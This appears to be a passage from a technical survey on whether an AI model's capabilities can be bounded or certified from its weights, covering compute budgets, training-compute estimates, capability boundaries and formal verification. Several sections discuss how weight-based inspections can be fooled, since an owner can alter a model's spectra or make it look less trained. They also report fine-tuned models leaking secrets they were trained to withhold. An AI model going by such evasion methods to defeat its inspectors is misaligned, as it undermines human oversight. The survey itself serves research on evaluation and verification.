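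Under the definition in the first section, a model "cannot" do a task only if it fails on every prompt in the allowed set P within the budget B. These results imply that if P includes prompts containing a complete program for the task, and B has no limit, this Llama 4 model can do any computable task. It would still lack facts that are in neither its weights nor the prompt. A useful upper bound must therefore either limit the budget or exclude prompts that already contain the solution.

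### The limit that remains

A model that reads and writes a total of T tokens, using at most c operations per token, performs at most T·c operations. If every way of doing a task with the given weights takes at least W operations, the model cannot do the task when T·c is less than W.

The value of c follows from the architecture. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, measured 109,243,372,873 operations when a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters processed 17 tokens. That is 6.4 billion per token, or roughly two per parameter. Attention takes more operations per token as the text gets longer, but 10 billion per token is enough for texts of up to 10,000 tokens. A model of this size with 10,000 tokens can therefore perform at most 10^14 operations.

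Suppose the task is to find the shortest round trip through 20 cities. There are 19!/2, or about 6 × 10^16, possible routes, too many for the model to check one by one within its budget. But the Held–Karp algorithm, published in 1962, builds the best route from the best routes through smaller sets of cities. It takes about 20² × 2^20 steps, or 420 million, so the budget does not rule out finding the shortest route.

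The limit is also loose because a model can't freely choose how to use its operations. Most of them multiply by weights that have nothing to do with cities. If the model wrote out Held–Karp one step per token, 10,000 tokens would cover only 0.002% of the work. Nobody has proved that it can't do more than one step per token, so the real limit is at some unknown point between 10,000 and 10^14 useful steps.

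Finding W is harder. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that computer scientists have proved almost no lower bounds on the running time of specific problems beyond the time needed to read the input, which is less than a single pass takes. A few cases are easy. For example, a model that may write 10,000 tokens cannot list all 2^40 strings of 40 bits, because the answer alone is too long. For most tasks of interest, however, W depends on a conjecture. Tomlinson and colleagues note that no transformer can solve NP-hard problems (which include finding the shortest round trip) with a polynomial number of tokens unless P = NP.

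Factoring a 600-digit number gives a stronger conditional limit. The best published methods for ordinary computers would need roughly 10^33 operations. A billion copies of the small Llama model, each with 10,000 tokens, would perform at most 10^23. As long as nobody finds a much faster method, the limit holds for any prompt and any fine-tuning that doesn't put the answer into the weights. But it applies equally to every program limited to the same number of operations, so an inspector learns nothing from it about this particular network.

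### How tools move the limit

With tools and helper models, the total becomes

operations ≤ T₁·c₁ + T₂·c₂ + … + E

where each model i handles T_i tokens at a cost of at most c_i each, and E is the number of operations that other programs perform.

A model's context length is the most text it can read at once. It limits T only if nothing outside the model stores the rest of the text. In the Llama 4 experiment, a procedure outside the model stored the string, so context length did not limit T.

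**Retrieval.** A search tool mainly adds information, which removes the storage limit. It can also return the result of a long calculation someone else has already done, and then W no longer applies.

**Code execution.** A processor core that runs a billion simple steps per second completes 3.6 × 10^12 in an hour, only 4% of the small Llama model's 10^14 operations. This adds little to the total, but a program can use nearly all of those steps for the task itself. The model would only have to write a few dozen lines of code, and the core could then finish Held–Karp for 20 cities in about half a second.

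Running a thousand copies of the small Llama model, with 10,000 tokens each, raises the limit from 10^14 to 10^17 operations. If the model can call a stronger model, the combined system may have skills that the inspected weights lack.

An inspector can calculate c from the weights and architecture. Whoever runs the model determines the rest of the budget, T and E. A company can restrict T and E while it keeps the weights private, but not after it publishes them.

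### An argument that goes too far

Sikka and Sikka argue for a much stronger limit. They estimate that a language model performs about N²·d operations on a prompt of N tokens, where d is the length of its internal vectors. Their theorem states that if the prompt contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, with n smaller than N, then a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate". They also count correct answers reached by accident as hallucinations. Like Le and colleagues, they rely on the time hierarchy theorem. It states that some problems can be solved in a larger amount of time but not in a smaller one.

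The main error is comparing the computation needed for the whole task with the computation done in one pass. A model that writes T tokens makes about T passes, and Merrill and Sabharwal's result shows that, with enough passes, a model with suitable weights can solve any problem in P, including those that take n³ time. The time hierarchy theorem also guarantees only that some hard problems exist, not that any of Sikka and Sikka's examples is one of them.

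Several of the examples fail even for a single pass. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the usual way takes about n³ operations. But a prompt that contains both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. Another example is counting the strings of length k that a set of n tokens can form. The answer is n^k, though Sikka and Sikka treat counting the strings as no easier than listing them.

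They also claim that checking a solution generally takes as long as finding it, so one agent cannot reliably check another's work. Matrix multiplication is a counterexample. To check whether AB = C for n × n matrices, one can pick a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 3n² multiplications. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time, so running it with 20 independently chosen vectors reduces the chance of missing an error to below one in a million.

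Sikka and Sikka address reasoning models directly and object that their token budgets are far smaller than many complex tasks require. They also accept that several models working together can do more than one. The paper is more defensible if read as claiming that, for any given model and number of tokens, some tasks need more computation than the model can perform, and its answers to those will be right only by luck or because it had stored them. That is correct, and it is a good reason not to trust an agent's report that it has checked every possible schedule for an airline's crews. But this is the same budget limit as before, and it doesn't support the claim that the architecture makes such tasks impossible for agents with more tokens or a computer.

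Complexity is also a poor guide to which tasks are hard for models in practice. *LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, without tools, on 12 classic problems with lists of 10 to 100 items. The length of a model's reasoning barely correlated with the problem's worst-case running time (rank correlations of 0.01 to 0.21). On lists of 80 items, a Nemotron model with 253 billion parameters needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy at sorting, which takes only about n log n steps, than at subset sum, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Sorting requires a long answer in which every item must be right, whereas a model can often find a subset by trying a few plausible combinations. Worst-case complexity describes how running time grows on the hardest inputs as their length increases without limit, but these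 lists were neither especially hard nor very long.

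## Can training compute be read from the weights, and what limit would it set?

The budget in the previous section covers only the operations a model performs while answering. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is usually far larger, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. If an inspector could read training compute from the weights, a low figure might be evidence that the model lacks advanced skills.

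### The estimate C ≈ 6ND

The usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) explains the factor of six. Running one token through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how each weight should change takes about twice as many, or 4N.

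The estimate leaves out the computation that attention uses to compare tokens with one another. This is a small share of the total as long as each training text has far fewer tokens than 12 times the number of values in one of the model's internal vectors. For vectors of 4,096 values, that means well under 49,000 tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, puts the share at usually less than 10% for the models of its time.

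An inspector can get the parameter count, N, from the file's header, but the number of training tokens, D, is not in the file. A network with 7 billion parameters takes 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 2 trillion tokens and 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 15 trillion, but both runs produce a file of 7 billion numbers. For a mixture-of-experts network, N is the number of active parameters, so the inspector also has to know how many experts the network uses for each token.

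Token counts vary too widely for a guess to be useful. *UberWeb* (2026) lists three models with 8 billion parameters that were trained on 1, 15 and 36 trillion tokens, and estimates their compute at 4.8 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Some developers publish no token count. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, assumes in its estimates that the Qwen3.5 models were trained on as many tokens as the older Qwen3.

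The weights do not determine how much compute was used to train them. Two training runs of different lengths could in principle end with the same weights, and anyone can copy a finished file without training anything. No proof could therefore derive an upper bound on training compute, C, from the weights alone. An inspector can only look for traces that training usually leaves.

### Traces of the training text

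Some of these traces are in the embedding table. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, measured the length of each token's row, treated as a vector, in four open models. The table of Qwen3.8-27B has 243 spare rows that no text can select, so they show what an untrained row looks like. Their typical length is 0.23, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens. In all four models, exactly 13 of the 256 single-byte tokens had the length of an untrained row, and those 13 are the byte values that cannot occur in valid text.

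The length of a row also roughly indicates how often its token appeared in training. For the single-byte tokens of Qwen3.8-27B, frequencies estimated this way were within a factor of four of an estimate from public text. But in some models the relationship does not hold for common tokens, and the method gives only a token's share of the training text. To convert that share into a count, an inspector would need D, the total number of training tokens, which Qwen3.8's developer has not disclosed.

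In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to infer what kind of text a model had learned from. They compared its weights before and after fine-tuning and searched a large public collection for documents that would cause a similar change. On a news classification test, a model trained on the documents they found reached 80% accuracy, while one trained on randomly chosen documents reached 65%. The benchmark was 88%. The method needs both sets of weights and does not estimate how much text the original training used.

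### Rounding the weights

Another approach is to quantize the weights, or round them to fewer bits, and measure how much worse the model gets. Early in training, the weights change a lot from step to step, so small rounding errors matter little. Later changes are tiny, and the model comes to depend on fine differences that rounding destroys.

Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, studied more than 1,500 rounded checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The models had 160 million to 12 billion parameters and had seen up to 206 billion tokens. Ouyang and colleagues rounded the weights to P = 2, 3 or 4 bits and measured the rise in loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. The best fit was

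rise in loss ≈ 0.017·D^0.525 / (N^0.226·P^5.50)

An inspector who measures the rise can solve this for D. Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters was trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens if its loss rises by 0.2 after rounding to 4 bits, and on 8.4 trillion if the loss rises by 0.3. Small measurement errors matter because doubling the rise multiplies the estimate by 3.7. These figures are also extrapolated from billions of tokens to trillions.

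In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) found that the rise in damage from rounding depends mainly on the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step. They followed six families of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, through their training. In one of them, SmolLM3, the damage stayed roughly constant for trillions of tokens and rose sharply only near the end, when the developers reduced the learning rate. They then trained their own small models on 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. Once they had lowered the learning rate, rounding did about the same damage to all of these models. They think earlier studies mistook the effect of the learning rate for an effect of the amount of data.

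Both groups studied ordinary training runs, not models altered to look less trained. Even so, common training choices make a model look less trained than it is, which would lead an inspector to set the upper bound too low. Higher learning rates and averaging the weights of several checkpoints both reduced the damage from rounding. The released version of SmolLM3 is such an average, and rounding harms it less than either of the two checkpoints that went into it. By Ouyang and colleagues' formula, it would seem to have been trained on less text than either.

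### The spectrum of a weight matrix

In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) tried to judge from a network's weights alone how well it had been trained. For each weight matrix W, they calculated the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which describe how strongly W stretches inputs in different directions. In a large random matrix, these values stay within a limited range. Training makes some of them much larger, and the number of eigenvalues of size λ then falls roughly as λ^(−α). A smaller α means that more of the eigenvalues are very large, which Martin and colleagues associate with better training.

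Researchers don't agree on the value of α above which a layer counts as under-trained. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives it as 4, while Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) give it as 6 in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*.

Martin and colleagues examined hundreds of public models. Within four series of image classifiers, a version of α weighted by the largest eigenvalue explained 89% to 98% of the variation in test error. But each series had only 4 to 19 models, and Martin and colleagues advise caution when comparing very different architectures. The weighted measure also failed on two language models with the same architecture, rating the original GPT above GPT2-small although OpenAI had trained GPT on poorer data. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) points out that the early work on α reported correlations across published models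 but did not test them under controlled conditions.

Mason-Williams and colleagues ran such tests by replacing single layers of trained networks with random numbers, then measuring the layer's α and the network's accuracy. In GPT-2, they could randomise many layers with little effect on performance, even though α for most of those layers moved far outside the good range. In ResNet34, an image classifier, many randomised layers had a good α while the network did little better than chance. Across four models of up to 774 million parameters, the rank correlation between α and accuracy was between −0.13 and 0.01. They also trained small networks while holding α within 2–6, 10–12 or 18–20, and found no meaningful difference in accuracy.

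They conclude that these measures are unrelated to performance or training. That goes somewhat too far, because a high α correctly identifies a randomised layer as untrained, even if the network can work without that layer. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) makes a theoretical case for the opposite view.

Even if α does track quality in honestly trained models, an owner could manipulate it, for example by randomising a layer that the network hardly uses. In a transformer, the owner could change α without sacrificing any ability. Each attention head uses its value and output matrices only through their product. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) explains that multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by that matrix's inverse therefore leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. This changes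 the eigenvalues of both matrices, so it can change α.

### Networks that read other networks

Researchers have also trained programs to predict a network's properties from its weights. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 tiny image classifiers, each with 4,970 weights, using many training settings. Simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean and variance of its weights, explained more than 98% of the variation in accuracy among classifiers of the same images.

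The predictor did worse on unfamiliar networks. When it was trained on classifiers of one set of images and tested on classifiers of another, the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy was 0.60 to 0.80. On 216 larger networks, the correlation was only 0.28 to 0.59. Multiplying all of a network's weights by 0.1 also shifted the accuracy predicted by a similar predictor by more than 11 percentage points on average. This scaling does not change any classifications in a network that uses ReLUs and has no bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its results). Unterthiner and colleagues' networks did have bias terms, so the scaling could have changed some of their classifications.

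In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) came closer to reading a capability from the weights. Each of 60,000 image classifiers learned to recognise one of 1,000 kinds of object. A larger network then identified that kind from the classifier's weights 71% of the time. When Atkinson gave it classifiers that had learned two kinds of object, its top two guesses were both correct only 1.4% of the time. The two-object case is the important one for an upper bound, because the inspector needs to know whether a network has learned anything besides its obvious task.

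Wolanowsky and colleagues extended the approach to small language models. For models with 90,000 to 150,000 parameters, their best network estimated how much of the training text came from each of three collections, with an average error of 12 percentage points. For models with 3 million to 5 million parameters, it could tell with 86% accuracy whether someone had fine-tuned them, compared with 50% for guessing. A model with 50 billion parameters is at least 10,000 times as large as any of these.

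Predicting accuracy this way is possible in theory, at least for simple networks. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) proves that weight-reading networks can approximate any continuous property of the function that a simple network computes. Training such a predictor for frontier models is the practical problem, because Unterthiner and colleagues trained each of theirs on 15,000 networks of known accuracy, and nobody has that many frontier models. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) also warns that performance predictions can be unreliable outside the architectures and data on which researchers have tested them.

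These experiments also didn't test weights that an owner had altered to deceive the predictor. An inspector who wanted firm evidence of training compute would need something from outside the file, such as cryptographic or hardware records of the training run.

### What a known amount of compute would limit

If such records showed that training took 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, the training run could not have carried out any calculation that needs more operations than that. For example, it could not have factored the previous section's 600-digit number with the best published methods. But the training text might already contain the factors, and the model could memorise them with very little compute.

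This gives no limit for skills such as programming, because nobody knows the least compute needed to learn them. The available limits are empirical. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines how models' scores depend on the compute used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It uses the scores of about 5,000 public models and tests of over 2,000 more. The models had also gone through post-training (later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning).

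A single top score may be a fluke, so Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. They call this the capability boundary and describe it with an S-shaped curve:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the logarithm of the pretraining compute to base 10, y₀ is the lowest level of the curve, y₀ + L is the highest, and a and β set where and how steeply it rises. The fitting procedure penalises a score above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it. This pushes the curve up until only about 2% of the scores lie above it. At 10^24 FLOP, the boundaries are:

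| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge of many subjects | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | hard competition mathematics | 53.9% |
| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | difficult science questions | 42.4% |

To test whether the boundaries hold over time, Zhang, Jin and colleagues divided the models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted each boundary to the models from one period and tested it on those from the next. For BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, newer models exceeded the old boundary more often.

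Even the stable boundaries fall well short of an upper bound. About 2% of models lie above them by design, and an error of two points could double that share. Each test extended only about three months ahead, but people may use a published file for years. The scores also come from a standard test procedure that doesn't try to get the best out of each model. The S-shaped curve, which accounts for compute, reduced the prediction error on later models by only about a fifth compared with one fixed boundary for all models.

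### Why the boundary moves

Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a run of 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP would achieve as much as a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP two years earlier. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so particular skills may improve faster or slower. The Densing Law shows a similar decline in the number of parameters needed for a given score.

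Better pretraining methods make an old boundary unreliable for models trained later, but they don't change what an existing model can do. New post-training methods can change that, because anyone with the weights can apply them to an old model.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expresses these improvements as compute-equivalent gains. The gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. For example, a prompting method has a gain of 5 if it improves a model's performance as much as training with five times the compute would. Most of the methods surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. To allow for a gain of 20, an inspector would have to treat a model trained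 with 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP as if it had been trained with 1.3 × 10^25.

That survey predates models trained to reason at length, and a single factor cannot describe every task. Zhang, Jin and colleagues' more recent data do not give a factor, but they show how much the effect of post-training varies across tasks. Models that have had only pretraining already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Compute may therefore be a steadier guide to a model's knowledge than to its skill at mathematics. Li similarly found that models of a given size had improved at science questions but not at recalling obscure facts.

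Distillation can make the compute figure misleading. In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model, which is often much larger. The student's 6ND covers only its own training, not the compute used to train the teacher and generate those outputs.

DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model compares two ways of training the same Qwen model, which has 32 billion parameters. After large-scale reinforcement learning, the model solved 47% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. It solved 73% when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the original weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. Even if each example had 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would take only about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute for the Qwen model's pretraining. An inspector who knew exactly how much compute had gone into the fine-tuned model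 would still not know how much it had gained from R1.

### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need closer scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither law treats falling below its threshold as proof that a model is incapable. The European Commission can place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the stricter category on other grounds, and a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it should not be in that category. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens is 16 times below the European threshold, so a compute-equivalent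 gain of 20 on some task would let it perform that task like a model above the threshold.

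## Can it be proved from the weights that a network never produces some output?

Parameter count, architecture and training compute limit a network only indirectly, because many different networks can have all three in common. The weights and architecture together determine every output, so an inspector could in principle prove that a particular network never produces a certain output, whatever the prompt. The most direct proof would be to run the network on every prompt, but the small model from the first section can take about 10^469 different prompts of 100 tokens, which is far too many to run.

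### One prompt against all prompts

One prompt can prove that a network produces an output, but a proof that it never does must cover every prompt. In complexity theory, a yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in co-NP if every "no" does. Feng and Stiller (2026) prove in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* that deciding whether some prompt makes a model leak a secret is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP. Deciding whether no prompt does so is co-NP-complete. If every model that never leaks the secret had a short, quickly checkable proof of this, NP would equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

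Feng and Stiller's framework limits the length of prompts and replies and includes a judge, a program that labels each reply as a leak or not. In the proof, they start from a logical formula and construct a model that reads its prompt as a list of true-or-false values and prints the secret exactly when those values satisfy the formula. Finding a leaking prompt is then the same as solving the formula, so certifying that the model never leaks means proving that the formula has no solution.

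Certification is even harder when the network picks its words at random. To certify that no prompt causes a leak with probability above 1%, even checking a single prompt can be hard, because the checker may have to count all the random choices that lead to a leak.

### Easy and hard cases of attention

General hardness results allow the model to be any program. Feng and Stiller also study attention itself and find that a small change in architecture can determine whether the problem is easy or hard.

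Suppose that one attention head reads the whole prompt, that the last token is fixed, and that the model gives the unwanted output when β + A/B > 0. Here β is a constant, B is the sum of the weights b_i that the head gives to the tokens, and A is the sum of b_i·v_i, where v_i is the value the head reads from token i. Since B is positive, the condition is the same as

βB + A = Σ_i b_i·(β + v_i) > 0

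Each token now contributes its own amount to the total, so the checker can build a prompt by choosing the token with the largest contribution at each position. If the total for that prompt is not positive, no prompt can produce the output. For 100 positions and 49,152 tokens, this takes about 4.9 million comparisons. The method still works if earlier layers combine tokens within short windows.

The shortcut fails when two layers in a row read the whole prompt, even with one head each. Feng and Stiller prove this with a network whose prompt divides the points of a graph into two groups. The first layer computes a number for each line of the graph, depending on which groups its ends are in. The second layer combines these numbers, and the network gives the unwanted output exactly when at least K lines run between the groups. Deciding whether such a division exists is a well-known NP-complete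 problem, so certifying that the network never gives the output is co-NP-complete. The construction needs only modest numerical precision, so the difficulty doesn't come from comparing almost equal numbers. (Another result in the paper, a lower bound on running time, assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which turned out to be false in October.)

The theorem covers a family of networks whose weights encode ever larger graphs. Feng and Stiller point out that it does not establish hardness for one fixed, trained model. A trained network may have structure that makes a proof easy, although nobody has a general way to find it.

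They also ran an experiment in which they could check every prompt on a fixed list of 4,096. They trained versions of two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, to memorise made-up 16-character secrets and refuse to reveal them. They then ran the full list on each of 48 combinations of a secret and a model version. In 30 of these, at least one prompt leaked the secret. A tester who tried 256 of the prompts at random would, on average, have missed every leak in 41% of those 30. Where only one prompt leaked the secret, the tester would have needed to try 3,892 of the 4,096 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

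A complete check rules out leaks only for the listed prompts and the exact way of running them. One secret leaked when the computer processed the prompts in groups of eight but not when it processed them one at a time. A separate search using other prompts also extracted this secret.

### How a verifier works

Neural network verifiers reason about a whole region of inputs at once instead of testing inputs one at a time. The user specifies the region and the unwanted outputs, and the verifier tries either to prove that no input in the region produces those outputs or to find one that does. Most verifiers combine three techniques.

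**Bound propagation.** The verifier calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take, layer by layer. Consider a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x)

Both x and 1 − x lie between 0 and 1, and so do their ReLUs. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 2. But the ReLUs change nothing here because their inputs are never negative, so y = x + (1 − x) = 1. The bound of 2 is valid but twice the true value, because y could reach 2 only if x were 1 in the first term and 0 in the second.

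Dividing the region into smaller pieces tightens the bound. On the piece from a to a + 1/k, the first term is at most a + 1/k and the second at most 1 − a, so y is at most 1 + 1/k. This proves that y ≤ 1.01 with a hundred pieces, but it can't prove that y ≤ 1 with any number of pieces. Dividing each of five inputs into a hundred pieces would make 10 billion boxes.

A better method carries formulas forward instead of ranges. If the verifier records that the first term equals x and the second equals 1 − x, x cancels in the sum and the bound is exactly 1.

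**Branching.** Formulas become approximate when the input to a ReLU can be either positive or negative. If that input s ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, ReLU(s) lies below the line u(s − l)/(u − l) and above the line αs, for any α from 0 to 1 that the verifier chooses. For example, let x range from −1 to 1 in

z = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

The first term is at most (x + 1)/2, and the second ReLU is at least α(2x − 1) for any α between 0 and 1. Setting α = 1/4 cancels x and gives z ≤ 3/4. This is the tightest upper bound that any α gives, but the true maximum of z is 1/2, reached at x = 1/2.

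The verifier can now split the problem by the sign of x. If x ≤ 0, both ReLUs are zero, so z = 0. If x ≥ 0, the first term is exactly x, and α = 1/2 gives z ≤ x − (x − 1/2) = 1/2. Together the two cases prove the exact bound.

**Exact solving.** For smaller networks, the verifier can give the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. It describes each undecided ReLU, with input s and output r, by a switch δ that is either 0 or 1:

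r ≥ 0, r ≥ s, r ≤ uδ, r ≤ s − l(1 − δ)

With δ = 1 these conditions force r = s, and with δ = 0 they force r = 0. The solver searches the combinations of switch settings and discards groups that cannot violate the property. In the worst case it has to consider every combination, and 50 switches have about 10^15 combinations.

### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest, which had 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses all three techniques. The range of networks was wide:

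| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | the controller is stable |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | the label stays the same if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Predictor of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | the prediction stays within a range, or moves in the right direction |
| Image generator with a checking network | 500,000–68 million | the generated picture shows a vehicle at about the requested distance |
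| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | the label stays correct when selected pixels change |

The tools were given these problems but did not necessarily solve them all. The problems for the largest networks were also narrow. The image generator had only five inputs, each restricted to a small range, and some of the VGG16 problems allowed only one pixel to change. Proving that a network never does something requires covering every input, and a proof about small changes to one photograph does not cover other photographs.

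The vision transformers are the networks in the table most similar to language models. To make verification feasible, their designers gave them only two or three layers with three attention heads each and used a simpler kind of normalisation than usual. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 90,000 times as large.

Verifiers mostly assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a proof with a very small margin may not hold for the network when it runs. The organisers therefore put counterexamples that met the output conditions only to within 0.0001 in a separate category, and did not use them to reject another tool's proof.

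Better tools may come quickly. Two researchers built the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. But faster programming does not remove the worst-case difficulty, and the user still has to state what the verifier should prove.

### Writing the property down

A verifier needs a precise description of the unwanted outputs. "The score for 'left' never exceeds the score for 'right'" and "the reply never contains this 16-character password" are both precise. "The network cannot help anyone make a nerve agent" is much harder to make precise, because help could be a paraphrase, a translation, a computer program or answers to ten harmless-looking questions, and its value depends on what the user already knows.

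Feng and Stiller's judge can detect indirect leaks, such as a password in a simple code, but only if some efficient program can decode them. Another language model could act as the judge. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of asking GPT-4 whether a piece of code contains bugs. Using a model as the judge makes the property precise, but a proof would have to cover both networks, and it would establish only that the judge never flags an output.

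A model that can repeat its prompt can produce any text of the allowed length, because the user can supply the text. A proof that a model never reveals a password must therefore exclude prompts that already contain it. For a proof that a model lacks a skill, it is harder to decide which prompts to exclude, because a prompt may contain only part of the solution.

The property must also describe how the model runs. A proof about a reply of 1,000 tokens has to cover 1,000 passes through the network. If the model can use tools, the proof must cover the tools too. After any fine-tuning, the inspector would need a new proof.

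A company can guarantee that a known secret never appears by adding a filter that replaces any reply containing it. But the filter is outside the network, so someone who has the weights can run the network without it.

### Shorter proofs from an explanation

A verifier normally has no information about the method a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) first worked out how a network does its task, then used that explanation to shorten the proof.

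"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer with a single attention head, and on average they got 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs right. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number one lower, so it attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output.

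Each proof has a general part and a calculation. The general part is an argument that a certain calculation on the weights never gives more than the true accuracy, for any network with this architecture. Running the calculation on one network's weights then gives a proved minimum for that network. Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the number of operations in this calculation, and tried 102 strategies, including these:

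| Strategy | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only extreme inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average. The worst cases are therefore inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on all the relevant inputs of this kind, it is also right on inputs that mix in more than one other number.

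The third strategy doesn't check even all of these. It considers parts of the network separately and assumes the worst about how they combine. The cruder version has the same weakness as the bound of 2 in the ReLU example, because it minimises two terms separately although both depend on the same number. Gross and colleagues moved most of that dependence into one of the terms, which doubled the accuracy they could prove, with about the same number of operations.

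A more faithful explanation generally gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. The main obstacle was the small, apparently random remainder that no explanation covered. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof established almost nothing.

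### Turning the method into an upper bound

All these proofs establish lower bounds. The same method could give an upper bound, because it works with any score. The inspector could score failures instead of successes, and a proof that the network fails on at least 99% of inputs would also prove that it succeeds on at most 1%.

To prove an upper bound, the inspector must instead assume that every unexplained part of the network helps it succeed. Explaining what the network mainly does is not enough, because the skill in question might be in the unexplained remainder. If much of the network remains unexplained, the proven upper bound on its success rate may be as high as 100%.

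An average also allows exceptions. With the strategy that checks only extreme inputs, the proved accuracy was 4.6 percentage points below the true accuracy. If a proof of failure had the same gap, the network might still succeed on about 770,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. Under the first section's definition, the average would also have to stay below the threshold for every allowed way of prompting.

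*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) later extended the method to networks that learn to combine the elements of a group, such as reorderings of five objects. Its explanation of these networks gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations did, which suggests that the earlier ones were incomplete.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) addresses the need to write each proof by hand. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers with one shared set of features, and derives a general recipe for turning that description into a proof. If e_(l−1) is the largest possible error after layer l − 1, the error after layer l is at most

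e_l = K_l·e_(l−1) + new error in layer l

where K_l is the most by which layer l can magnify a difference between two inputs. If every K_l were 2, an error in the first layer could grow by a factor of 33 million over the next 25 layers. For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories, the recipe gave meaningful bounds for individual feed-forward layers but none for the whole model. The errors were too large.

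### Estimating how rare an output is

A less demanding goal is to estimate the probability that a network produces an unwanted output when given a prompt from a precisely defined distribution, such as random English words. Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, call this low probability estimation.

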